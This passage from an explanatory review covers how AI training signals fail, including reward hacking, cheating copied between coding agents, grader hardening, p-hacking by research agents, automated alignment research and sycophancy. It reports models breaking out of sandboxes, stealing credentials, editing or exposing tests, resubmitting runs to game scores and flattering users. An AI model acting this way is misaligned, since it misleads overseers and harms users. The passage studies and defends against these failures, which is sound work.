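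Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for such a tendency directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They fine-tuned models to believe that a grader rewarded one action while the developers wanted another, then observed which action the models took. OpenAI's o3 increasingly chose the action the grader rewarded as its reinforcement learning progressed. Training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

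In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to hack its rewards also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. According to Rogero, further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

In August 2026, Anthropic researchers followed this up in *training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), training a large Claude model in 80 environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, it never made an unauthorized attack. The trained model seemed well behaved when a test had no obvious grader, so ordinary safety tests could easily miss the problem. Because the researchers deliberately chose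 vulnerable environments, the result doesn't show how often normal training has this effect.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Vaid tested whether agents learn to cheat from one another, mostly using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna on problems from ImpossibleBench. The instructions banned tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if a task was impossible. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code that showed whether each entry had passed the tests. Among agents whose record contained a cheat that had passed, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

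A third of team agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

Rejecting cheats was only partly effective. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, but they can also learn how to pass the test from a rejected one. This second effect was probably unusually strong here because no honest program could pass the faulty test, so teams with an honest way to succeed may be less influenced by rejected cheats.

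How far cheating spread also depended on the task and the model. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but on a second problem none of 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid reports that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that in another setting an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

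Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on their next problem (70%, against 32% of those that had seen an empty record). The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Warnings worked best early. After an honest teammate posted a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied a cheat marked as accepted.

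Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, but similar behaviour has appeared without a planted cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a project in which false proofs entered a shared library, where other agents found them while looking for good techniques. It is unclear how much such sharing adds to cheating. OpenAI agents exchanged exploits on a message board in a 2026 incident, but Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that they were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

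### Protecting the grader

Isolating the grader blocks the most direct attacks. Gupta and Joshi report that hardening the environments of tool-using agents cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success. They also cite an automatic repair method that fixed 9 of 11 hackable coding tasks for $3.60. Most such work has to be done separately for each environment, and it doesn't stop an agent from finding the answer elsewhere. Rogero notes that when the Qwen Team blocked certain actions on GitHub, agents tried other commands.

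Hidden tests catch code that works only on the visible inputs. They can't catch a copied fix, because it is correct and passes. Failing them doesn't prove cheating either, since a genuine attempt can have bugs. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) therefore combined hidden tests with AI judges, a check for edited test files and human review. Hidden tests can also leak if an agent is allowed to submit repeatedly. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to expose a hidden test suite.

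Developers can also attack a verifier before training starts. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generated wrong answers to test deliberately faulty checkers for toy tasks. A code checker accepted 55% of the wrong programs at first, 26% once it stopped counting printed text as a correct result, and none once it also used hidden tests. A simple search found an exploit in a mathematics checker within two tries in 94 of 100 trials.

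A stricter checker may also parse fewer answer formats. Ray compared two existing tools on 100 answers, 40 right and 60 wrong by a strict standard. Both tools accepted all 40 right answers. The first also accepted 10 of the wrong ones. The second accepted none of the wrong ones, but it could parse only 76 of the 100 answers, compared with 90 for the first.

Cleaning the training examples worked best in the number puzzle. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating solutions before the imitation stage, Qwen2.5-7B hardly cheated and honestly solved about 78% of the puzzles. The cleaning requires a reliable check of every example, but only once. Penalizing cheating during reinforcement learning also worked fairly well and needs only a way to detect edited files.

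Changes to the prompt also reduced cheating, but they lowered honest success more. A strict ban on changing the tests reduced honest success to zero, and a milder ban left it near 40%. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that permits the model to exploit the loophole, then drops that instruction afterwards. This nearly eliminated cheating in later use, but honest success fell early on and only partly recovered.

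*Right in the Right Way* (2026) adds a second reward learned from human demonstrations. On the same puzzle, the model cheated very little even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating, and it was nearly as accurate as a model trained on the true reward. The method depends on most demonstrations being honest and, according to the paper, won't always prevent reward hacking.

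## Research evidence as a slow and partial check

A test suite runs the same program that the user will run. Many claims can't be checked this way, such as the claim that a drug prevents strokes or that a training method makes AI models more honest. Checking them requires a study, which measures something narrower than the claim, such as outcomes for a few thousand patients over two years or one small model's responses to a few hundred prompts. The result supports the claim only if certain assumptions about the design hold. In a drug trial, researchers assume that random assignment made the groups alike and that patients who dropped out resembled those who stayed. Results can also take months, while a training run like DeepSeek's needs 512 verdicts at every step.

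### What a significant result is worth

In many fields, a finding passes if it is statistically significant. Researchers calculate a p-value, which is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as theirs if there were no real effect. By convention, the result is significant if p is below 0.05, a threshold called α. A properly run study of an effect that doesn't exist therefore has a 5% chance of passing. A study's power is the probability that it detects an effect that does exist.

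Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, combined these quantities into the probability that a significant finding is true:

probability = (power × R) / (power × R + α)

Here R is the number of true hypotheses that scientists test for each false one. This formula is the same as the earlier one for the share of passes that are right, but in different symbols.

Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, so R is 1/9. With 80% power, they detect 80 of the true effects. But 45 of the 900 false hypotheses also pass, so 80 of the 125 significant findings, or 64%, are true. With 20% power, the figure is only 31%. It drops much further when true hypotheses are rarer. In Ioannidis's example, researchers test 100,000 gene variants, of which about ten affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power, a variant that just passes the threshold has about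 a 1 in 800 chance of being one of the ten.

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a critique subtitled *Problems in the Analysis*, agree that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but they call Ioannidis's argument partly circular because its model treats even strong studies as weak evidence. Ioannidis pointed out in a 2007 reply that the formula works with any threshold, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. In *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022), Neves, Tan and Amaral simulated effects that varied in size instead of treating each hypothesis as true or false. Low power, bias, unlikely hypotheses and selective publication together still produced many false positives.

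The 5% error rate also holds only if researchers choose their analysis before they see the data. Suppose they try ten independent analyses and report the best. If there is no real effect, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Even if the extra attempts detect all 100 true effects, about 361 false ones also reach significance, and the share of findings that are true falls from 64% to 22%. Ten analyses of the same data usually overlap, so in practice the share falls by less.

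### How often findings replicate

Repeating a study with new data removes most chance errors. In the example with 80% power, 64 of the 80 true findings and about two of the 45 false ones would pass a second time, so 97% of the findings that pass twice are true. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) makes this case for replication. By the same arithmetic, 47% of the original findings would fail to replicate even if every researcher behaved perfectly, and about a quarter of those failures would be real effects that the second study missed.

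Actual results are often worse. Moonesinghe and colleagues cite a survey of links between genes and common diseases. Researchers had studied 166 of these links at least three times, and only six replicated consistently. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration reported its replications of 100 psychology studies. A significant effect appeared in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the replications. In 2018, Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* with much larger samples, and 13 (62%) replicated.

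A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false, because the second study may have missed the effect or differed in an important detail. However, effects in both projects averaged only about half their original size. The original estimates were systematically too high because a result is more likely to pass the threshold and be published when chance has pushed the estimate up.

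### Agents that choose their own analysis

AI agents now do much of this work and can try many analyses quickly. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. A properly run test would give a significant result about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%, and the highest rate was 98%. At a false-acceptance rate of 88%, a significant result is almost no evidence that a finding is true. In the earlier example, 792 false findings would pass alongside at most 100 true ones, so a significant result would raise the chance that a finding is true only from 10% to 11%. The agents' rates should not be expected when a researcher specifies the analysis, because the prompt encouraged them to search for something impressive.

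Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run. This failed because the list of tests they corrected for also depended on what they had seen in the data.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a remedy that would be impossible with a human analyst. They reset the agent's memory and rerun it on many random subsamples of the data. They also run the analysis it originally chose on each subsample. They then calculate λ, which is how often the agent chooses that analysis when its p-value is low, divided by how often the agent chooses it overall. By Bayes' rule, the corrected p-value is λ times the reported one. If λ is 2.4, a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.07 and is no longer significant. In simulations, this correction brought the false-positive rate close to 5%. The method takes many extra runs, and it doesn't correct for a person who rewrites the prompt after seeing the results.

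An agent's analysis can also drift towards a view it has been given. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents survey data and asked whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. A short paragraph in the prompt gave each agent a view for or against immigration, and all had instructions to be rigorous. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one. The two sides' results were nearly identical in the first round, then diverged as the agents saw more results. The gap between their final estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views on immigration. When the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real link, a smaller gap remained.

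Reading the reports would not have exposed this. Across four such questions, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of 160 reports. In a sample of 40, a majority of three reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics passed 78%. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so anyone who wants a particular answer can afford to run analyses until one gives it. A policy rewarded for reports that pass review could learn to search this way too, because the reviewer sees only the analysis it chose.

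*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) provides contrary evidence. Researchers explicitly told two coding agents to pick the defensible result that best matched a hypothesis. The share of estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, but neither increase could be distinguished from chance. The second agent did, however, adopt looser rules for what counted as support in five of 20 runs, up from one. Miao and colleagues' agents may have diverged more because they had ten rounds to react to their own results.

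The usual defence is preregistration, in which researchers write down their analysis plan before they see the results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists extra choices that the plan should specify when the subjects are AI agents, including the model version, prompt wording and available tools.

### Signals a research loop can use

An automated research system needs feedback to decide which ideas to pursue. The main sources of feedback differ in speed and in what they can miss.

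| Signal | Usual wait | Main cost | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Minutes to hours | Computing | Noise, gaming, narrow coverage |
| Reproduction of a known paper | Hours to days | Computing and grading | A wrong original, a leaked answer |
| Laboratory measurement | Days to weeks | Equipment and materials | Faulty measurement, narrow conditions |
| Forecast that later resolves | Weeks to years | Waiting | Luck, leaked outcomes |
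| Peer review | Months | Experts' time | Disagreement between reviewers |

Benchmark scores are the easiest kind of research evidence to optimize. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes agents that looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Their score was the share of the performance gap they recovered, where 1 means matching a model trained on the correct answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, the agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

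Reproducing a published paper tests a wider range of skills. OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) asks agents to rebuild machine learning papers from scratch, and an AI judge grades the work against detailed rubrics. The best agent at launch scored 21%. Researchers use PaperBench mainly to measure agents. If it were used as a reward, an agent that repeated an experiment properly could still lose marks for failing to match an original result that was a fluke.

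Laboratory experiments provide evidence that no one has published yet. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a system in which GPT-5 designed experiments for an automated laboratory. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making protein without living cells, and the cost of production fell by 40%. The experiments tested only one protein, so they don't show that the recipe works as well for others.

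Forecasts usually take too long to resolve, but developers can train on questions whose answers already exist if the model hasn't seen them. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 to predict which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks. It was right 77% of the time. On a subset about language processing, it scored 64%, compared with 49% for human experts.

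Peer review assesses more of what people want from research, including originality and importance, but a second set of reviewers may reach a different verdict. In 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 23% of them. Because the conference rejects most submissions, this means a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A single acceptance is therefore weak evidence of quality. In 2025, the company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a conference workshop, and one scored high enough for acceptance.

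Citations could substitute for reviewers' opinions. *TastyBench* tests whether models can predict how quickly papers gain citations, but says that citation speed is probably a poor measure of a good project.

### Automated alignment researchers

Two studies from August 2026 show how much depends on a quick, measurable outcome. In the first, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), research agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and revealing private information. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, write a training method, apply it for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip and receive a score.

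The team designed the score to be hard to game. They measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one each method closed on three to five benchmarks, then took the geometric mean. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and none on another would average 45% across those two, but its score would be zero. A method failed outright if it significantly reduced the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Each agent also had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any results, much like preregistration.

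For all ten failures, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The team had used the hidden benchmark to choose which methods to test on larger models, so it also ran Petri, an automated audit based on simulated conversations, which played no part in that choice. On Petri, models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison. The variety of benchmarks mattered, because agents that optimized only one did not find a method that generalized.

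In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the training hardware, while a researcher earned $150 an hour.

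Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. Each researcher submitted an idea without seeing a score or being able to revise it. The agents' result was the best of about 150 methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of two points, the winner would look about five points better than it was. An error of that size can't explain a 65-point lead, but it could change the result of a close contest.

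Some agents tried to exploit this noise. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those 39 the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. One of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard, although the team never reported a cheating attempt as its best method.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the AI choose the direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well.

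### Judging proposals before anyone tests them

The second study, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), used human judgement without experiments. Ten safety researchers rated 135 AI-written research proposals. Four researchers read each proposal, rated it alone, discussed it with a partner and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Recordings of the discussions showed that some disagreements came from misreading the text, but more came from different expectations about what would work or different views of what matters.

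To get a usable answer key, the team kept only the 92 pairs where one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores matched the key an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and every other model was within the range expected from guessing. With 92 pairs, the 95% interval around 60% runs from about 50% to 70%, and it should be wider because many pairs share a proposal. Fable 5 reached 60% only at its maximum reasoning effort, and it fell to 48% at low effort.

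Part of the gap arises because models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its question, although both they and the researchers had instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 pairs with a shared question right. Models did better on those 18 when the team hid the question.

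In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the researchers could talk to each other and the models could not. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either side had enough time or information to form a considered opinion.

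Claude Opus 4.8 did the research in the first study and was no better than chance in the second. These results are compatible, because an agent that can test 150 methods doesn't need to know in advance which one will work. Fast, cheap experiments and a carefully built score can make up for weak judgement, but not when an experiment takes a year and the budget covers only one, or when nobody knows how to score the outcome.

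*TASTE* doesn't show that the models' choices would lead to worse research, since nobody carried out the proposals. It judges the models by their agreement with a small group of researchers, who may share blind spots. A better comparison would ask people and models to predict which of the automated researchers' methods would score highest, before anyone ran them. The trained forecaster from 2025 suggests that models can learn this kind of judgement when past outcomes are available. Chen and colleagues propose using such forecasters to choose between expensive experiments.

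That would still be judgement about benchmark scores. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry more about the parts of safety research that have no such scores. They argue that even agents that don't intend sabotage could make systematic errors there that neither people nor other agents notice, and that developers could then become confident that an unsafe system is safe.

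## Human judgement of writing

Someone can eventually test a research proposal by carrying it out. Most essays and stories have no such test, so a model learning to write usually depends on readers' opinions. How useful those opinions are depends on what they measure.

### What readers' votes can measure

A text may have a real level of quality that each reader perceives with some error. If the errors are independent, averaging many readers' judgements removes most of the error. For example, if each reader picks the better of two essays 60% of the time, a majority of 25 readers picks it about 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

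Some psychologists define creativity by expert agreement. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes a definition under which a product is creative to the extent that expert raters independently agree that it is. It also cites a 2004 study that found very high agreement on the creativity of teenagers' essays, poems and stories. Under this definition, however, experts who share a prejudice can't be wrong. Professionals can also reach different decisions about the same text. In a 1975 experiment, the publisher Houghton Mifflin rejected a Jerzy Kosinski novel, submitted under a pseudonym, that had already won the National Book Award. The rejection letter praised the writing, so the decision may have had more to do with sales than with quality.

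Readers may also want different things. If 60% prefer plain prose and 40% prefer ornate prose, nobody is mistaken. Collecting more votes gives a more precise estimate of how many readers prefer plain prose, but it doesn't make plain prose better. A system that always follows the majority gives the other 40% prose they like less.

Factual claims in an essay are true or false regardless of what readers think. If 60% of readers share a mistaken belief, most of a panel of 101 readers will endorse it about 98% of the time, so looking the claim up works better than asking more readers.

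### Turning comparisons into a reward

To learn from readers' comparisons, a reward model gives each text a score, r. Its training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and exp(−1) is 0.37, so the probability that a reader chooses A is 1 / 1.37, or 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make readers' actual choices as probable as possible. If 90 of 100 readers chose A, a difference of 2.2 would fit their choices best. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the probability, because it depends only on the difference between them.

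The formula has no term for who the reader is. If half of readers choose A over B nine times out of ten, and the other half choose B just as often, each text wins 50% of the votes and both get the same score, as they would if every reader were indifferent. Three equal groups of readers can also rank three texts so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. No set of scores can reproduce this pattern, and the best fit gives all three texts the same score.

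Training can then exaggerate the majority's preference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard result for training that penalizes moving away from the starting model. The ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(k × r) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where r is the answer's score and k is the strength of optimization. Suppose the starting model writes in styles A and B equally often, and A scores 1 point higher because 73% of readers prefer it. At k = 1, the policy uses A 73% of the time, which matches the votes. This rises to 95% at k = 3 and over 99% at k = 5, where readers who prefer B would almost never get it. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that for 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference".

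### How often readers agree

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, measured agreement among two kinds of reader. They asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of acclaimed authors, and gave AI models the same task. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

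Some of the AI excerpts came from models that were given only a prompt with instructions and examples. Others came from versions of ChatGPT that the researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on one author's complete works. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means readers favoured the AI excerpts. Kappa measures agreement between readers, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

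| Readers | AI text | Odds ratio, quality | Kappa, quality | Odds ratio, style | Kappa, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Prompted | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| General readers | Prompted | 1.82 | 0.08 | 1.06 | 0.10 |
| Trained writers | Fine-tuned | 1.87 | 0.67 | 8.16 | 0.54 |
| General readers | Fine-tuned | 5.42 | 0.12 | 16.65 | 0.26 |

The majorities are smaller than the odds ratios make them look. A ratio of 1.87 means the AI excerpt won 58% of the time, and 5.42 means 70%. When two options are equally popular, a kappa of 0.41 means that two readers agree about 70% of the time, and 0.08 means 54%. General readers therefore agreed on quality about as rarely as the safety researchers who rated research proposals before discussing them.

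As a group, though, the general readers clearly preferred the prompted AI text that the trained writers rejected, so their votes were not pure noise. A reward model trained on both groups' votes would mostly learn the taste of whichever group cast more. Kappa alone can't show whether readers who disagree have different tastes or are just unsure. Asking people to judge the same pair twice would help, since unsure readers would often contradict themselves.

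The two groups also gave different reasons. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, general readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and how easy a text was to follow, while trained writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. This companion study used the same design and apparently the same writers, so it isn't an independent replication.

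*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists six earlier comparisons of AI and human writing. AI did better in both studies with average readers, one of which included work by Shakespeare, and worse in both studies with literary experts. Those studies also used different AI models and human writers, so the readers may not explain the whole difference. Experts and other readers may differ in how they judge whether phrases make sense in context. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), an AI judge's ratings of this matched the preferences of crowd workers but not those of experts, while its ratings of novelty matched both.

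### Optimizing too hard against a reward model

A reward model copies readers' preferences imperfectly, and a policy can exploit the imperfections. Measuring this exploitation with human readers would take a very large number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used most of the 100,000 comparisons it labelled to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

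The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. The gold score followed one formula for best-of-N selection and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-N: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

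Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly over-optimization reduces it. Both depend on the proxy. If, for example, α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold reward under best-of-N peaks at 1.25 when d = α / 2β = 2.5, and is back to zero by d = 5. The KL divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, so the peak would come at about 1,400 attempts.

Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N formula to searches of up to 1,000 attempts, and the formula correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Penalizing distance from the starting model had the same effect as stopping early. They also show that simple random error in the proxy would slow the growth of the gold score without making it fall. The fall therefore suggests that the policy found systematic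 errors in the proxy.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Dropping the reward model therefore doesn't eliminate overoptimization, and correcting for answer length didn't either.

More recent work explains how the safe amount of optimization depends on the data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified model that

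gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true reward among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit, and only more comparisons can. They raise it slowly. If p is 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises the limit by about 40%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form fitted the results closely.

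*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall when training with some AI judges. Training with others produced a policy that scored well on a creative-writing benchmark by deceiving the model that graded it. All these experiments use a model as the standard of truth, so they can't show what happens when people approve of the wrong thing.

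### When people approve of wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with programming problems and questions about long stories, both of which have known answers. They trained small models on rewards designed to imitate human approval. The rewards for story answers came from models trained on human judgements, and those for programs came from the two simplest tests. Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes to judge each story answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

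Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. With a reward model built for the story questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. For programs, that share rose by 18.3 points. After training, people judging the story answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing between the two options.

A later critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious faults in the setup. The reward models were never given the story, and the policy received an extract so short that 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from it. When the critics supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. They retested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. The original experiment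 still shows that wrong answers can become more convincing when the reward has little access to the truth, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect.

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

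Users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response. It began withdrawing the update on April 28. A larger trial would probably not have helped, because it would still have measured what users liked, and OpenAI's mistake was to treat that as the goal.

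Later studies trace where sycophancy comes from. Shapira and colleagues had public reward models score pairs of answers to users who had stated a mistaken belief. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the mistake. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from more attempts made agreement more common on these prompts and less common on the others. Optimization can therefore reduce sycophancy when corrections score higher than agreement.

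Preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of small open models at different stages of training. Base models, which had only learned to predict text, already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and they gave a professor more weight than an unreliable source. That weighting can be sensible, since a professor's opinion is evidence. But every model with further training was more likely than its base model to drop a correct answer when the user merely objected. This was true even of models that had been trained to imitate example answers but not yet trained on preferences.

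Two sets of experiments with users show why approval is a risky reward. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created assistants by giving GPT-5.4-mini different instructions, then assigned about 400 people to them, either to discuss policy or to get feedback on emails. The table shows how three of the assistants performed on separate benchmarks.

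| Assistant | Agreed with users' stated views | Accurate under pressure from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Told to agree and validate | 89.5% | 8.7% |

People found the accurate assistant less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They did not rate the openly sycophantic assistants higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one already agreed so often. An AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails, so the lower ratings didn't reflect worse emails. The accuracy figures come from different questions, so the ratings don't show that people preferred falsehoods to facts. People may have disliked the accurate assistant's manner.

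### Training that improved writing

In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, readers judged that fine-tuning improved the models' writing, but the models learned by imitating authors' books, and the readers only judged the results. The experiment therefore shows that training can improve writing, but not that human preference is a good reward for it.

The improvement held for both groups of readers, though general readers favoured the fine-tuned models by a wider margin. Across all readers combined, the AI excerpts won more than half of the quality comparisons for 28 of 30 authors, and the lead was statistically significant for 21. However, the human writers were imitating someone else's voice in short passages, so the result is weak evidence of how AI writing compares with their own best work or with whole novels.

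Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them they had preferred AI text. Many lost confidence in their own taste, and some began to see the value of writing in the author's process and intention. If readers value a text partly for its author's intention, a blind comparison does not measure everything they value.

Comparing two texts at a time also fails to show when a model repeats itself across many texts. A striking phrase can help a story win a comparison, but can become a cliché once the model uses it in thousands of stories. A reward that scores each text separately does not penalize this repetition.

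AI detectors indirectly measure sameness, because they rely on features that machine-written texts share. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted AI excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. Trained writers were much less likely to choose prompted excerpts with high detection scores, while the scores had little effect on general readers' choices. A group of measurable style features, particularly cliché density, accounted for 16.4% of this effect among trained writers before fine-tuning and no significant share afterwards.

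Fine-tuning thus seems to have removed some habits that the prompted models shared. The detector may also have missed the fine-tuned excerpts because they were unlike the AI text it was trained on. A direct test would be to collect many stories by the same model, measure how closely they resemble one another, and ask readers to judge the whole collection.

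## Language models as judges

A training run can produce hundreds of attempts at every step, far more than people can read, so developers often use a language model as a judge. Unlike a reward model, which has to learn from many human comparisons, a judge can start from written instructions alone. Its prompt contains the task, the attempt and usually a reference answer or a rubric. Its verdict may be a yes or no, a score, or a choice between two attempts. A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, while a non-reasoning judge gives the verdict immediately.

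*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical judge prompt for questions with known answers. The judge receives the question, the policy's solution and the reference answer, and may output only YES, for a reward of 1, or NO, for a reward of 0. The prompt tells the judge to ignore superficial differences in format and to output NO if the solution is unclear or incomplete.

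### Turning a rubric into a reward

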